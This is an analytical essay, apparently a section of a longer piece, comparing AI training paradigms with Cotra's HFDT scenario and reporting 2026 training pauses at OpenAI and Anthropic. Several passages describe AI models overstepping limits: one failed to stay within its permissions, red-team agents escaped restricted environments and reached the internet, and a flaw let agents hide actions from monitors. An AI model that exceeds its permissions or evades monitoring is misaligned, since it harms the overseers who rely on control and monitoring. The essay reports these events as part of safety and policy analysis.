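David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They expected learning from human data to bring diminishing returns, because that data contains only what people already know. Each agent would learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or a patient's heart rate.

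"Welcome to the Era of Experience" still accepts human feedback when it reports the consequences of what an agent did. Experts who score a cake recipe by reading it are judging in advance what will work, whereas people who eat the cake can report how it tastes. If the feedback comes from people who ate the cake, an unusual recipe that experts would dismiss can still succeed. This directly addresses the worry that a model cannot become better than the people who grade it.

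The best evidence for training AI through its own practice comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practicing with software that checks proofs.

But both systems could practise inside a computer. A medical agent can't try 100 million treatments on patients, and one treatment may take years to show its full effect. Measurements can also mislead. An agent rewarded for lowering a patient's heart rate might recommend a drug that harms the patient in other ways. Silver and Sutton suggested using users' feedback to adjust which measurements count, but this brings human judgment back into the reward.

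For that reason, HFDT could include most of their proposal. Cotra already expected Magma to reward Alex for efficient chips and confirmed hypotheses, and Cursor trains its model on what customers do with the code it writes. Only a version with no human judgment in the reward would fall outside her definition. Replacing separate episodes with continuous learning over a long lifetime would be the larger change, and most developers had not made it by late 2026.

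A related argument is that agents need a body. AAAI's report says that text leaves out much of what people take for granted, and that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. It can learn causes by acting and seeing what changes. But the report adds that this doesn't strictly require a body, and an agent that edits a program and runs the tests also learns from its actions.

### Learned world models

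Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models lack an adequate model of the world. In September 2026 the French business publication Alliancy reported that he still did not consider them a viable path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found a company that develops an alternative.

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. In LeCun's preferred design, it predicts an abstract description of the result rather than every visible detail. If a glass is about to fall off a table, the model needs to predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land. An agent can use the model to test several actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The agent plans by searching, as a chess program does, but it has learned the rules from observation.

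This could let a system plan for a new task without practising it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which uses such a design, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, which is very little by the standards of reinforcement learning. It could then use a robot arm to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen in training.

Small errors in prediction, however, build up more over a research project that takes months than over the seconds it takes to move a cup, because each step starts from the result of the last. Someone also has to define how to measure success, which is simple for the position of a cup but not for "a promising theory". LeCun's route has produced much less evidence of success in programming, mathematics or office work than language models have.

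If search inside a world model worked well enough, it could replace most of the reinforcement learning in HFDT. Developers could also use world models to simulate training environments for an ordinary HFDT run. Alex itself has a simple world model, since it learns to predict the next screen image.

### Methods that generalise better

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks AI still needs a better way of learning. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that the field was returning to an age of research after several years of scaling.

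Sutskever compared current models to a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though he thought the models had practised even more. Most people would expect a student who also did well after only 100 hours to have the better career. He also suspected that researchers choose training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests and still make simple mistakes in practical work.

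Sutskever cites people as evidence that better learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might help explain this, since it prepared people to see and move, but Sutskever argued that people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for those.

But he did not say how to build such a system. The gap may also have narrowed, since GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than most people needed. The model had already gone through an enormous amount of training, so the result doesn't refute his point about how much practice a model needs before it learns quickly.

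If someone finds a method that lets models learn more from each task, developers can use it in HFDT and buy fewer tasks. But if a model could learn a job from a few corrections, as Patel wants, developers would have little reason to train it on a huge collection of tasks first. Learning from corrections would then replace HFDT, although a company with plenty of money might still combine the two.

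### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the easiest route became harder to follow because training had become a security risk. Reinforcement learning depends on letting a model try things, and a model good at hacking may try something that affects computers outside the company.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company went on to pause some of its training, partly because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Other interruptions followed:

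| What stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Concerns about security and model behaviour | Several weeks in summer |
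| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions | Shelved |

The Anthropic entry comes from its own 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, according to Reuters. That decision counts against one part of the least-resistance argument, because OpenAI's safety training had not made the model fit to sell.

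OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that many Astra workloads were still waiting for safer environments. A new monitoring system also has to run alongside the model, with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

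OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Xiaomi spent 43.8% of its reinforcement learning budget on generating attempts, so the same overhead would have added about 9% to the cost of its run. OpenAI's costs vary a lot between workloads, and Xiaomi's run may not be typical. Still, an expense of this size is unlikely to drive a large company to another method, and weeks of delay may cost it more.

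Industry leaders also began to call for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. Evaluators may find problems, but their presence alone doesn't slow development. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

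### What has happened since

OpenAI used its September training pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It restarted training on 1 October.

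The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access blocked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company has since released a newer model, Astra 6.2.

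### Did companies race forward?

Cotra's racing assumption was that companies would not pause before their models could defeat humanity. Many safety researchers hoped that companies would pause and become more careful once their models reached a dangerous level of capability. She doubted this because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going, and everyone else to feel pressure to reach more advanced AI first.

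In the summer of 2026, AI companies seem to have done, on a small scale, what the safety researchers hoped for. Two leading companies interrupted valuable training after warning signs, and one of them held back a product. In September OpenAI repeated a commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Someone who assumed that companies never slow down for safety would not have predicted this.

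OpenAI's two pauses in training were short, however, lasting 25 days in total. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, halting all progress for 25 days would make that length about 15% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The real effect may have been smaller, since much of the research continued, or larger, since some work remained on hold for longer. OpenAI then resumed the same kind of training with stronger containment.

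OpenAI's safety work now goes further than the naive effort Cotra imagined. Some measures are familiar, such as improving reward models so that they penalise unsafe behaviour and training on more situations where a model could do harm. But OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and Cotra's baseline included nothing like them. OpenAI describes the detectors as a way to raise alarms and does not say that it trains models against them. If it did, it would be giving feedback on a model's internal computation, which Cotra placed outside baseline HFDT.

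A harder test of the racing assumption would be a pause that lasts for months while a competitor catches up. One commenter on the 2022 post argued that companies race because they expect a large advantage from being first, so they would expect to lose a lot from such a pause. Cotra also warned that if one company shut down its model, another might deploy a similar and perhaps more dangerous one. Xiaomi's run makes that easy to imagine, because it was cheap and the company has published the training software.
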